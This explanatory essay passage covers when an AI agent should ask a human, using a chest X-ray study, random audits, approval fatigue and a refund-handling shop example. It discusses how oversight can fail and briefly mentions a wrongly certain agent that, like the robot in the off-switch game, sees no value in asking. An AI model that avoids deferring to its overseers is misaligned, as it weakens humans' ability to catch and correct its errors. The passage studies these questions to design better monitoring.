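The researchers tested the measure on 500 chest X-rays, using an AI classifier, five radiologists and five conditions, which gave 25 radiologist-condition pairs. With equal penalties for both kinds of error, in all 25 pairs the images on which the radiologist's answer added more information also tended to be those on which it was more valuable for the decision. When the researchers penalized a false alarm five times as heavily as a missed condition, in 18 of the 25 pairs the radiologist's answer never changed the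 best decision. Even among the images where radiologist and model disagreed most, an average of 97% of the answers had no estimated value for the decision.

With equal penalties and enough time for the radiologists to review 10% of the images, choosing images by this measure led to 8.8 more correct decisions per 100 images, compared with 3.9 for choosing at random. A shop that wants the clerk's help with today's tickets should therefore choose which ones to send to the clerk in a similar way.

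This is a strong argument against using random checks to improve individual decisions, but random checks have a different purpose. The measure relies on estimates of how likely the agent is to be right. An agent that is wrongly certain will estimate the value of asking as near zero, as the certain robot in the off-switch game did. Estimating how the clerk's answers relate to the truth also requires records of those answers. Shah and colleagues had comparable records, with readers' answers for every image. They warn that a wrong choice of penalties can leave some groups of patients without review, and recommend auditing which patients lose it.

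The same logic does apply to a floor as a whole. Evidence that the agent's error rate has doubled is useful only if the shop would then pause the agent, retrain it or check it more often. If the shop would carry on regardless, its random checks provide only practice and training data. A shop should decide before the checks begin what would count as a bad result and how it would respond.

Sometimes the clerk has a useful fact but can't decide the case any better than the agent can. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) give an example in *To Ask or Not to Ask*. Two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is right. The machine has only one fact and the expert only the other, so the label is right half the time whichever of them decides. If the expert tells the machine the missing fact, the machine is always right.

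The shop's agent could likewise ask the clerk what a customer said on the phone instead of asking whether to pay. This deals well with the problem of the less accurate clerk, but it gives the clerk no practice in deciding refunds. Pugnana and colleagues also work out which cases to ask about when there is an upper limit on questions, but they don't consider a lower limit.

### Attention and automatic approval

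A minimum rate of asking doesn't guarantee that anyone thinks about the questions. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare. Rational managers may then skip oversight, delay adopting the better AI, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Suppose carefully reviewing a ticket takes €3 worth of effort and the shop pays a bonus for each error the clerk catches. If 1% of tickets are wrong, the bonus must be at least €300 to make the effort worthwhile. At 0.1%, it must be at least €3,000. If the shop plants errors so that one ticket in ten contains one, €30 is enough. In parallel review, the clerk has no proposal to approve and the shop can score every answer, so it doesn't have to wait for a rare error to find out whether the clerk is paying attention.

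Anthropic makes a related argument that regulations requiring particular forms of involvement, such as a person's approval of every action, "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks the focus should be on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. It points to experienced users of its coding agent, who approve fewer actions themselves but interrupt more often. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its argument.

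The argument doesn't count against a low minimum rate of random checks, though, which is one way to find out whether people are still able to intervene. Anthropic itself calls for more monitoring of agents after deployment, and notes that outside software, checking an agent's work may take the same expertise as doing it. An excessive refund, for example, can go unnoticed because it doesn't cause a crash, as faulty code can, and the customer is unlikely to complain.
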